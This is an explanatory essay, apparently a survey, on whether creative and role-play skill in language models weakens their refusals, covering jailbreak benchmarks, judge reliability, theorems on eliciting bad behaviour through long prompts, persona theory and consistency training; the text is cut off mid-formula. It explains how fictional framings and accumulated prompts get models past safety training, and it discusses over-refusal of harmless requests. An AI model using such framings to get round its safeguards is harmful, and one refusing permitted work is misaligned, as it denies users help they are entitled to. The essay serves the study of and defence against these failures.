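# Does creative ability in language models inherently weaken their refusals?

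## Refusal, creative generation and what "inherent" would mean

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, which it learns to do from an enormous collection of existing writing. Companies build chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude on these models. Users want the assistants to write fiction, play characters and follow odd instructions about style. The companies also train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and both aims apply when a harmful request is part of a creative one. Creative ability might always make refusals somewhat less reliable. Developers might instead be able to keep full creative ability without weakening refusals, or the answer might depend on the kind of harm.

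### How a text predictor comes to refuse

Pretraining teaches a model only to continue text, so at that stage it will continue a recipe, a sonnet or a threatening letter alike. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) names two standard steps: instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good replies, and preference optimisation, which trains it towards replies that raters preferred. Developers include harmful requests among the examples and favour replies that decline them.

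*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, includes creative-writing or role-play data in its post-training, the same stage at which models are trained to refuse. Both kinds of training change the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

OpenAI trained its earlier models to either comply in full or refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt appeared. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, say this works well against openly malicious prompts but can be brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a method that judges the reply instead. According to OpenAI's announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, training penalizes replies that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for more severe breaches, and rewards replies within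 the policy for being helpful. An informative refusal that offers safer alternatives can count as helpful.

A story changes how a request looks far more than it changes what the text would enable someone to do, so training on outputs should in principle hold up better under fiction. OpenAI found GPT-5 Thinking both safer and more helpful than its predecessor o3, but the published comparison groups prompts by the user's intent and doesn't show how much of the gain carries over to stories and role-play.

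### Measuring refusal

For measurement, a refusal is any reply that gives no harmful help, whatever its tone. Xie and colleagues count a reply as fulfilling a request if it contains substantial content that directly assists the harmful purpose, even if it opens with an apology. They count any other reply as a refusal, including a cheerful "sure" followed by nothing useful. Harmful compliance means giving the harmful help requested. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks change only the frame, meaning the setting around the request, such as a story, a poem or an assigned character. Refusal robustness is how reliably a model keeps refusing a request when its wording or frame changes.

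Earlier sets of harmful prompts for testing refusals covered topics unevenly, with self-harm requests about a third as common as fraud requests. Xie and colleagues therefore wrote or collected ten requests for each of 44 topics. They then reworded all 440 in 20 ways, such as in slang, with misspellings, as questions or in other languages, which added 8,800 prompts. Across more than 50 models, how often models fulfilled the requests varied significantly with the rewording.

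MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, measures the same weakness. Its benchmark scores a model's safety under ordinary conditions, using a baseline of 1,200 text prompts in twelve risk categories, and then scores it again under attack. The difference is the "Resilience Gap". All 39 models MLCommons tested scored lower under attack than at baseline.

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a test counts as answered. The judge that does the counting may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice of judge can affect the rate more than any other factor. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested one attack method on three small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when judged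 by a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies only restated the request, so they contained neither a refusal phrase nor any help.

Replies to fictional requests seem especially hard to judge. When Nguyen and colleagues placed harmful requests in a fictional frame, a classifier trained on human preferences counted none of the 150 cases as successes, while the language-model judge counted 56. Without human labels for those replies, we can't tell which count was more accurate. The judge therefore needs to be checked before accepting any figure for how much stories weaken refusal.

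The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, ninety attempts give a success rate of about 60%, although the model is no weaker on any single attempt.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) state a general condition for avoiding such problems. Two attack success rates support a claim about which model is safer if they estimate comparable quantities, with matching requests, attack conditions and definitions of success, and if the judge measures success accurately. They liken a bad comparison to a drug trial that compares three-year survival in one group with two-year survival in the other.

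A model could score perfectly on all these tests by refusing everything. Researchers therefore also test for over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both failures in 21 open-weight models, most of them now old. They found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.032). Some of their results on one benchmark:

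| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests but still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. The harmful-compliance figures are less reliable than the refusal figures for harmless requests, because a second judge gave substantially different results for them. Still, general caution and resistance to harmful requests look like separate traits, so a test of whether creative training weakens refusal has to measure both.

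Recent commercial models do much better on plain requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no standing instructions, the model gave a harmless reply to 94.67% of single harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. On the consumer site, where standing instructions precede every conversation, it gave a harmless reply to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the benign ones. The weights were identical, so part of a model's apparent robustness in refusing comes from its standing instructions. Anthropic's reviewers also found the new model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that could make a harmful request seem legitimate, and they had seen a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Claude Opus 5.

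### Measuring creativity

Hou and colleagues split creativity into quality (whether a response is valid and does its job), novelty (how far it departs from ordinary answers) and diversity (how widely a model's answers range across repeated attempts). They scored 17 models on eight tasks, including unusual uses for everyday objects, short stories and maths problems that call for a new solution. A model that did well on one measure of diversity tended to do well on the others, and the same held for quality. The novelty measures correlated poorly with one another, with one pair at −0.25. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the reference point, since novelty can be judged against earlier writing, known solutions or common associations.

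Novelty is also a flawed measure of creativity because random words can score highly on it. A popular test, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible and scores the average distance in meaning between them. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) found in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* that two baselines with no creative ability outscored the leading models on this test.

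In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) collected scores from 55 models and found that a model can produce a striking answer without producing different answers each time. GPT-5.4 had the best average on the noun test, but it used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Schapiro and colleagues also compared five pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. After instruction tuning, the average score was higher (81.4, up from 77.4), but the number of distinct words across forty lists was lower (97, down from 296). This narrowing of a model's range of answers to an open-ended prompt is called diversity collapse. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) likewise reports that a model's range of output is separable from its success at the task, and suggests that developers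 may be able to improve each independently.

Role-play fidelity is another distinct ability. It is how closely a model's words and actions match the character it was asked to play. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Schapiro and colleagues test it. A model might write excellent verse but drift out of character within a page. Fidelity also has the most obvious connection to refusal, because a faithful portrait of a cruel character includes lines that the default assistant would not offer as its own. It is much harder to see why skill at listing many uses for a bottle should make a model less likely to refuse.

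The claim that creativity weakens refusal combines several claims, and a study can support one without supporting the others. Comparisons between models are also confounded by general capability. Schapiro and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between a creative-writing ranking based on user votes and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Their two measures of output variety correlate negatively with the same exam, at −0.59 and −0.32. Ranking models by writing quality therefore largely ranks them by general capability, while ranking them by variety tends to put weaker models first.

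### Two explanations from 2023

The standard account of why safety training fails comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which dates from the period of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The paper proposes two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise when a model's capabilities conflict with its safety goals. Post-training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests. When a prompt brings these into conflict, the model sometimes follows the instructions instead of refusing. In a role-play, for example, the model is instructed to stay in character, and refusing would break that instruction.

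Mismatched generalisation occurs when safety training fails to extend to a domain in which the model is capable. Pretraining covers nearly every style and genre that people have written in, while safety examples cover far fewer. A model may therefore read and write a form fluently without having learned to refuse harmful requests in it. This is one possible explanation when a model refuses a request in plain prose but not the same request in verse.

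The two explanations imply different remedies. If the cause is mismatched generalisation, adding safety examples in the neglected form should restore refusals there without reducing the model's skill in that form. If the cause is competing objectives, wider coverage would help less, because the model may detect the harm and still comply when another objective outweighs safety. The remedy would be to change the relative weight of the objectives, which could make the model less likely to follow unusual instructions. Both causes may contribute to the same failure, and they often cannot be distinguished from the model's behaviour alone.

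Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This standard is demanding, but it does not imply that the conflict is permanent. The causes also remain unsettled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes they proposed as a prominent hypothesis.

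### Three readings of "inherently"

In its strongest form, the claim that creative ability inherently weakens refusal means that no possible model could be good at creative work and also refuse reliably however a request is framed. One working counterexample would refute this, although "reliably" would have to mean a stated rate on a stated set of prompts, because no finite test covers every framing. Failing to find a counterexample would prove little. All 39 models in the MLCommons test scored worse under attack, but the benchmark does not measure creativity, and a model with no creative ability may do just as badly. Strong support would have to come from an argument about the abilities themselves, for instance that voicing a poisoner convincingly and explaining how to poison someone draw on the same skill. Studies of model internals can test such an argument by checking whether the mechanisms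 behind the two abilities overlap.

A weaker version of the claim covers only models trained by current methods. Comparisons across many models can provide evidence about it if they control for general capability. Schapiro and colleagues do this for creativity tests. They subtract the part of each benchmark score that a model's MMLU-Pro result predicts, then check how well the creativity test predicts the remainder. A study of refusal could use the same method.

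Training experiments are stronger evidence, because a researcher can add creative training to one copy of a model, hold the safety training fixed and compare refusals between copies. Al Hasan and Biswas found that tendencies to refuse or comply stay fairly stable within a model family across sizes and generations, and they infer that post-training objectives matter more than architecture. The inference is tentative because they had few generations per family and the differences between families were not statistically significant. If it is right, a conflict between creative ability and refusal under one training recipe could shrink under another. The move from comply-or-refuse training to safe completions is one such change in recipe.

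On the narrowest reading, particular training data weaken the refusals. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, and a role-play set might happen to contain characters who give real harmful help. A model trained on it could refuse less often because of those passages, not because of the role-play itself. To test this, a researcher would fine-tune copies of one model on sets that match in length, style and quality and differ only in whether they contain harmful compliance. If refusals weaken only after the harmful set, the harmful examples are the cause. If they weaken after the clean set too, the researcher still needs a third copy, fine-tuned on harmless, uncreative material, because any further training might undo some of the earlier safety training.

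## The case that the conflict is inherent

The strongest claim is that the conflict holds for every possible model. Arguments that might support it come from information theory, a theorem about long prompts, and the observation that role-play and jailbreaks seem to depend on the same ability.

### Safety as a constraint on creative work

Varshney and Varshney (2023), in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, make the information-theoretic argument in a very short paper. They call an artefact creative if it is both high-quality and novel. Quality depends on the application. They measure novelty by how much the artefact changes the statistics of earlier work in its field, which they call the inspiration set. If *P* is the distribution of the inspiration set and *P*′ is the distribution after someone adds the new artefact, its novelty is the relative entropy between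 the two:

*D*(*P* ‖ *P*′) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *P*′(*x*)]

The sum runs over the types of work, *x*. It is zero when the newcomer leaves the distribution unchanged and grows as the two distributions differ more.

Suppose a collection holds four heist stories and four ghost stories. A fifth heist story moves the shares from 1/2 and 1/2 to 5/9 and 4/9, so its novelty is 0.009 bits. A first courtroom drama would instead score 0.170 bits, about nineteen times as much. If the collection had held forty stories of each kind, the same drama would have scored 0.018 bits. This fits the Varshneys' remark that creativity is easier in a young field.

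The argument rests on a trade-off between quality and novelty. *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019) derives a limit on how much of both a system can achieve together, and on average, higher quality comes with lower novelty. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models' answers to a creativity test, where ratings of originality and usefulness correlated at −0.49. Because of the limit, the combinations of quality and novelty that a system can achieve lie in a region bounded by a curve of the best ones. Safety requirements rule out some outputs, which shrinks the region and makes creativity harder.

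The underlying mathematics is simple. Let *A* be the set of all artefacts a system could produce, *S* the safe ones among them, and *f* any score that combines quality and novelty. The best member of *S* is also a member of *A*, so the best score in *A* must be at least as high:

max over *S* of *f* ≤ max over *A* of *f*

The two are equal whenever at least one of the top-scoring artefacts is safe. Ten invented story ideas, each with made-up marks out of ten, show when the constraint has a cost:

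| Story idea | Quality | Novelty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse keeper hears his dead wife | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| A crew robs a casino | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Two sisters each inherit half a letter | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| A detective has to break her own alibi | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| A town rearranges its streets every night | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| A trial told through the stenographer's mistakes | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| A war told through laundry lists | 5 | 8 | 13 |
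| Words drawn at random | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| A poisoner's memoir with a working recipe | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| A hacker's diary with working malicious code | 4 | 9 | 13 |

A ban on the last two ideas leaves eight, and the best total is still 16. If the poisoner's memoir had scored 9 and 8, for a total of 17, the same ban would have lowered the best total by one point. Even then, a memoir that left the recipe vague might score just as well, in which case the ban would not lower the best total at all. So the inequality shows only that safety can't raise the best attainable score, not that safety lowers it.

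How often the constraint matters depends on how many of the best ideas it excludes. If harmfulness were unrelated to creative merit, a ban on one idea in five would remove the best idea one time in five, and a ban on one idea in a thousand would remove it one time in a thousand. The two may not be independent, since much admired fiction is about crime and cruelty. But a story can depict a crime without giving usable instructions for it, so a rule against such instructions excludes far fewer stories than a rule against the subject.

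The inequality is also about the best artefact that exists, which a system might not find. Varshney and Varshney themselves note that people are often more creative under constraints. A constraint can push a limited search away from its usual results. For instance, GPT-5.4 would have had to vary its noun lists more if the test had banned "quasar".

Current models seem to fall short of the limit for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, including Lav Varshney (2025), asked 35 models to find connections between unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress, and to invent new concepts from them. About one invention in five reused two or more properties that another model had invented for the same item, and even the leading models struggled to blend two ideas into a coherent third. A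 ban on dangerous instructions seems unlikely to hold a model back in such a task, although safety training could still make its harmless answers less varied as a side effect.

Varshney and Varshney assume that the safety constraint holds and ask how it affects creativity. Even where safety does reduce creativity, this doesn't show that creativity weakens refusal. A system that always produced the best safe artefact could be extremely creative without ever producing an unsafe one.

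Their trade-off implies weaker refusals only with a further assumption about training. Suppose developers reward creative merit and subtract a penalty for harm, without excluding harmful artefacts outright. With the memoir at 17 and the best safe idea at 16, a model that maximises its reward will write the memoir if the penalty is less than one point. Creative pressure would then weaken refusal, but a larger penalty would fix the problem without lowering the score of any safe idea. This is hard in practice because the training process has to identify which ideas are harmful. If it misses some, a large penalty won't help with those, and if it mistakes harmless ideas for harmful ones, the model will over-refuse.

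Varshney and Varshney conclude that most natural applications are feasible despite the trade-off between creativity and safety, because applications tend not to need both. They argue that writing boilerplate needs safety, for example, while inspiring a poet needs creativity. Their argument leaves out the case where a user asks for a story that contains real harmful help, and the assistant needs both.

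### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) come closer to an impossibility result about refusal in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They prove, under certain assumptions, that if a model retains a harmful behaviour with any positive probability, some long enough prompt will bring it out. Training that makes the behaviour rarer increases the length of prompt required, but such a prompt still exists.

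They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, *P*₋, and a well-behaved one, *P*₊:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read any prompt. A mixture like this is easy to motivate, because training text comes from many sources and some are nastier than others. The theorem also needs these conditions:

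- The weight α is greater than zero.
- The ill-behaved component stays bad whatever the prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
- The two components remain distinguishable. In text drawn from *P*₋, each further sentence favours *P*₋ over *P*₊ by more than a fixed amount β on average, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. After a prompt *s*, the ill-behaved component has weight α*P*₋(*s*) / *P*(*s*) and the well-behaved one has weight (1 − α)*P*₊(*s*) / *P*(*s*). Dividing one by the other cancels *P*(*s*) and leaves the odds:

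odds after *s* = [α / (1 − α)] × [*P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*)]

So the new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the prompt's probability under the ill-behaved component to its probability under the well-behaved one. For a passage of several sentences, that ratio is the product of the ratios for each sentence, given the sentences before it.

Suppose the prior odds are a million to one against the ill-behaved component, and each sentence is ten times more likely under it. After three sentences the odds are a thousand to one against. After six they are even, and after eight they are a hundred to one in its favor, so about 99% of the weight is on the ill-behaved component. If a developer makes the prior odds a thousand times lower, it takes nine sentences to reach even odds instead of six.

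The theorem turns this into a guarantee. Some prompt of

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. With α at one in a million, a tenfold shift per sentence (β ≈ 2.3) and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 7.6, so eight sentences are enough.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common protections. If a developer generates *n* replies and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the bound rises by ln *n* / β, or two sentences in the example when *n* is 100. Standing instructions at the start of a conversation help more, because the guaranteed length grows roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. Refusals also help, because each one becomes part of the text the model reads next and counts as evidence for the well-behaved component.

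They also tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, a chat model Meta released in 2023. Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so they used a version fine-tuned to show the bad trait as a stand-in for *P*₋. The chat model's behaviour shifted after roughly three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. But they tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Expressing an attitude takes no special knowledge, so the experiment is weaker evidence about requests for dangerous instructions.

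The assumption most open to doubt is that α is fixed and positive. The theorem explicitly doesn't cover behaviour that training has removed altogether. It also needs a single value of α that works for prompts of every length, and the tiny probability that language models give almost every string of words doesn't guarantee one. If a model becomes less likely to produce harmful text as a prompt becomes more suspicious, the probability it gives to long harmful passages could fall so quickly that no fixed share of *P*₋ fits inside its distribution. In the mixture, text typical of the ill-behaved component always raises that component's odds, whereas a real model could learn to refuse in response to the same text.

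In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether models behave like this kind of mixture. They measured how the probability of a behaviour rises as a prompt accumulates examples of it, then fitted a curve derived from Bayes' rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviours relative to the pretrained version, but enough examples still brought them back, as Wolf and colleagues' theorem would predict.

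Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners, because curves with no Bayesian basis fitted their data about equally well. They also suggest that instruction tuning may change only the prior because it uses so little computing power compared with pretraining. In small models that they trained from scratch, preference optimisation changed more of what the models had learned about each task than plain fine-tuning did, and it made the Bayesian curve fit less well. How deeply training changes a model may therefore depend on the method and the amount, which would make the weakness a result of current practice.

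#### Whether the theorem singles out creative models

Creative ability is not a quantity in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which uses the prior weight of the bad behaviour, how bad it is, and how easily one can tell it apart from good behaviour. The theorem applies even to a program with no creative ability, such as one that can write only two sentences, one polite and one rude. Suppose the program's well-behaved component writes the rude sentence 10% of the time and its ill-behaved component writes it 90% of the time. The theorem applies because each rude sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by nine.

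Creative training could still matter by raising β, since a model that writes vivid characters might separate its villains more sharply from its default assistant. A higher β would shorten the prompt needed. In the worked example, a hundredfold shift per sentence would bring even odds after three sentences instead of six. But safety training may also raise β. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in its pretrained version. They conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, and so easier to elicit with the right prompt. If they are right, a high β does not by itself indicate creative skill.

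Later impossibility results are just as general. *Jailbreak Paradox* (2024), a work in progress, argues that without a fixed and deterministic definition of alignment, nobody can make any model immune to jailbreaks, "irrespective of its power and alignment". If this is correct, it applies equally to weak and capable models, so it gives no reason to blame creativity.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions, and their set-up is closer to the problem of fictional frames. They divide a prompt into a concept (what it asks about) and a query (the wording around the concept). They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query only changes how likely those answers are. They also assume that safety training doesn't eliminate harmful answers and that an attacker can shift the model's distribution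 of answers by up to a distance ε. They then show that a jailbreak probably exists unless the model's answers are concentrated well inside the safe zone.

In this framework, a story can't give a model harmful knowledge it lacks. Creative training might plausibly change ε, because a model that responds strongly to instructions about setting, voice and character could also be one whose answers move further when the wording changes. Su and colleagues don't test this, and a model that adapts its style need not become more willing to give harmful content, since it could change every sentence of its reply to suit the story and still leave out the dangerous part.

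Su and colleagues do show that part of the weakness comes from how developers train models. Standard preference training penalises a model for drifting too far from an earlier version, which keeps it fluent and helpful. The earlier version still gives some probability to harmful answers, so the penalty helps preserve them. For harmful prompts only, Su and colleagues instead measured drift from the earlier version's response to a safer form of the prompt. Average attack success fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on a sample from another. The model scored 6.6 on a general test of helpfulness, compared with 6.8 after standard training and 6.3 before either kind of training.

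Changing the training objective made the same model harder to jailbreak, with little loss of helpfulness. The gains are modest and attacks still often succeed, so this doesn't solve the problem. The helpfulness test also doesn't measure creativity separately, so the result can't rule out a loss of creativity.

Impossibility results in this area always hold something fixed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, defines a fundamental limit as one that applies to every training algorithm, given a fixed reward and base model. Developers can change both, so such a limit can show that one model has reached the best available compromise, but not that every future model must face the same compromise.

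### Role-play as a shared skill

The most direct argument for an inherent conflict is that jailbreaks framed as fiction rely on the same behavior that makes a model a good creative partner. The model plays whatever character the user assigns, accepts the story's premises and continues the story from them. If both uses depend on one ability, developers can't remove the weakness without making the model worse at creative writing.

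The argument's best-known foundation is *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), though the paper's aim was to describe chatbots without treating them as human. According to the paper, a chatbot is always playing a character. The developer's opening instructions describe a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that assistant would. Its training data supply many other characters from novels, screenplays, interviews and news stories.

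The model doesn't commit to one of these characters in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a player in a guessing game who has to think of an object. A person picks one and sticks to it, but a chatbot only makes each answer fit its earlier ones, and it may name a different object if the user regenerates the final reveal. They likewise describe the assistant's character as a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. The opening description is necessarily brief, and later text can extend or overwrite it. A user can therefore coax the chatbot, deliberately or not, "into playing a part quite different from that intended by its designers".

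Shanahan and colleagues say that with a chatbot it is "role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no authentic voice beneath the characters. If so, the assistant that refuses is also a character, and a model skilled at switching characters is skilled at dropping that one. They also point out that role-played actions have real consequences when a chatbot can send emails or move money, so calling the result fiction doesn't make it harmless.

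More recent work grounds the argument more firmly in how developers build assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A forum copy, *The persona selection model*, compares language models to actors or authors with a vast repertoire. On this view, developers create the Assistant using the same ability that lets a model play a villain. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) links role-playing to refusals directly, observing that roleplay jailbreaks rely on an ability that developers deliberately train into some models.

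This case is stronger than the other two because it specifies a creative skill and how that skill could weaken refusals. It is also narrower, since it concerns role-play fidelity and willingness to accept a frame, not originality or variety. It also overlaps with the competing-objectives explanation.

The argument leaves out a step, however. For a fictional frame to produce harm, the model has to accept the frame and then also supply the harmful help within it. As a rough formula:

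chance of harm = chance of accepting the frame × chance of giving harmful help once inside it

Suppose a model accepts half of the fictional frames that contain harmful requests, and gives real help in 2% of the frames it accepts. Its overall rate of harmful compliance is 1%. If role-play training makes it accept every frame and changes nothing else, the overall rate doubles to 2%. This is the most convincing form of the shared-capacity argument, and it would produce a real correlation between creative skill and weaker refusal. But if safety training also cuts the rate of real help in accepted frames to 0.2%, the model will accept every frame and its overall rate will still fall to 0.2%, a fifth of the original.

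The conflict is inherent only if developers can't make a model less likely to produce harmful material in fiction without making its fiction worse. That seems unlikely for most stories. Readers need to believe that a poisoner knows her trade, but they rarely need a method they could follow. A writer can show her expertise through confidence, habits and consequences. The argument is more plausible where the text itself is harmful, as with convincing propaganda, because a writer can't leave out the persuasive part and still deliver what the scene requires.

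Much also depends on which character the model adopts when it writes. When a user asks for a villain's monologue, the model might become the villain, or it might remain the Assistant and write the villain's lines, as an author can write a murderer's lines and still decide which details to include. If the model becomes the villain, its refusals have to survive the change of character. If it remains the Assistant, the character that refuses still controls the text, and a better author may be better at writing the scene without the dangerous part. This second case is compatible with Shanahan and colleagues' account. Their phrase "all the way down" suggests that nothing beneath the characters makes the decisions, but a character can itself be an author. Measurements of how far a model moves from its default persona could help determine which of the two happens.

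Shanahan and colleagues concentrate on pretrained models and say it is unclear how further training affects the role-play picture. They remark that safety training can "attenuate a model's creativity", but they offer no measurements. Like the Varshneys' argument, that remark concerns the effect of safety on creativity, not whether creativity weakens refusals.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that giving Llama-2-7B a conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack method by 56 percentage points, that of another by only 4, and that of a third not at all. The same trait also had different effects in different models, and the paper concludes that no trait is inherently safe or unsafe. Llama-2-7B is old and small, and all three results involve deliberate attacks, so they are weak evidence about ordinary fiction. But they count against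 the simplest version of the argument, in which playing any character weakens refusals by a similar amount. They are consistent with a more careful version, in which role-play creates vulnerabilities that only some prompts exploit.

Developers may also be able to use a model's ability to take on a role to strengthen its refusals. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) proposes training a safety-minded role into a model's weights as a defence against jailbreaks. Earlier researchers had found that instructing a model to play a positive character gave only limited protection, while negative characters could make it much more toxic. That asymmetry supports the shared-capacity argument, at least for characters assigned in a prompt. Training might make the role more stable, and a model that is good at staying in character would then be harder to talk out of refusing. The trained role could still fail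 in styles and settings that its training examples didn't cover, just as ordinary refusals can.

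## The case that refusal can be separated from creative skill

The opposing view is that writing well does not itself make a model give harmful help. On this view, if a model refuses a request in plain prose but answers it inside a story, its safety training has failed to carry over to fiction (mismatched generalisation), and more safety examples in story form should fix the problem. Another version of the view leaves the model unchanged and uses separate classifiers to filter what reaches the user.

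### The same verdict in every frame

Let *r* be what the user asks for and *f* the frame around it. The goal is a model whose verdict, to help or to refuse, depends only on *r*:

verdict(*r*, *f*) = verdict(*r*) for every frame *f*

A model can adapt the wording of its reply to whatever creative form the user chooses. It would still withhold a working nerve-agent recipe, whether the user asked for it as a question, a ballad or a play, but it would write a ballad about a chemist. If a model can make the same decision however the request is written, creative skill need not weaken its refusals.

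A model that refused everything would also satisfy this rule, so invariance is useful only if the model judges plain requests correctly. Applying the rule also requires separating the request from the frame, which is hard when the text itself does the harm, as with propaganda. Researchers usually add a frame to a plain harmful request and assume that the request hasn't changed.

### Consistency training

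Consistency training tries to build this invariance into a model. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it on five models from Google's Gemma and Gemini families. The version that reduced jailbreaks most works like this:

1. Take a harmful request that the model refuses when a user asks plainly.
2. Pair it with a reframed version that the model answers.
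3. Save the model's refusal of the plain version.
4. Fine-tune the model to give that saved refusal in reply to the reframed version.

If *x*′ is the reframed request and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the words of the saved refusal, the fine-tuning step minimises

loss = −Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*′, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each next word. The loss is low when the model, having read the story, already finds every word of the refusal likely.

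The model generates its own training answers, so developers don't have to write new refusals whenever their policy changes. But the method can only extend refusals the model already makes. If the model answers the plain request, training on that answer would make it consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain version and answered the reframed one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model.

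They also tried training on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. The loss is the squared distance between the activations for the plain and reframed versions of a request, measured over the text that both versions share at the end. The model learns to process both versions similarly without copying any particular reply.

Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, were:

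| Test | Before training | Trained on saved refusals | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training on saved refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers on the first test, but the model also began to refuse more than a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. Those requests are written to look like jailbreaks, so they resemble eccentric creative prompts more than most harmless test questions do. A model that refuses them has learned to treat a jailbreak-like framing as a sign of harm, when the goal was for it to ignore the framing.

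This over-refusal may be avoidable. Irpan and colleagues left out the harmless but suspicious-looking examples that developers normally mix in. They expect that adding them would reduce over-refusal, but they didn't test this. Some of their other models did better even without such examples. In Gemma 2 27B, training on activations cut harmful answers on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5%, while the share of harmless requests answered rose by one or two points on both test sets. The separability view predicts this pattern, but those two sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed.

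These tests measure only whether the model answered, not how good the answer was, so a model could pass them while writing duller stories. Irpan and colleagues do describe one difference in style. Gemini sometimes refused flatly and sometimes played along with the role-play while withholding the harmful help, and the activation-trained version did the latter more often. Irpan and colleagues suggest that training on saved refusals may make replies less varied because it pushes the model towards particular words, but this is a guess from reading examples.

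Playing along without helping is much closer to what a writer would want, because it keeps the character and the voice.

### Training on the model's own replies

A model trained on saved refusals copies fixed text and never practises on its own responses, so it may memorise how the training examples look. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a teacher and a student that start as identical copies of one model.

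The teacher never changes. At each training step, the student reads the reframed request and writes its own reply. The teacher reads the plain request and works out how likely it would have been to write each word of the student's reply. For the word *y*ₜ, the training signal is

δₜ = log π_student(*y*ₜ | *x*′, earlier words) − log π_teacher(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier words)

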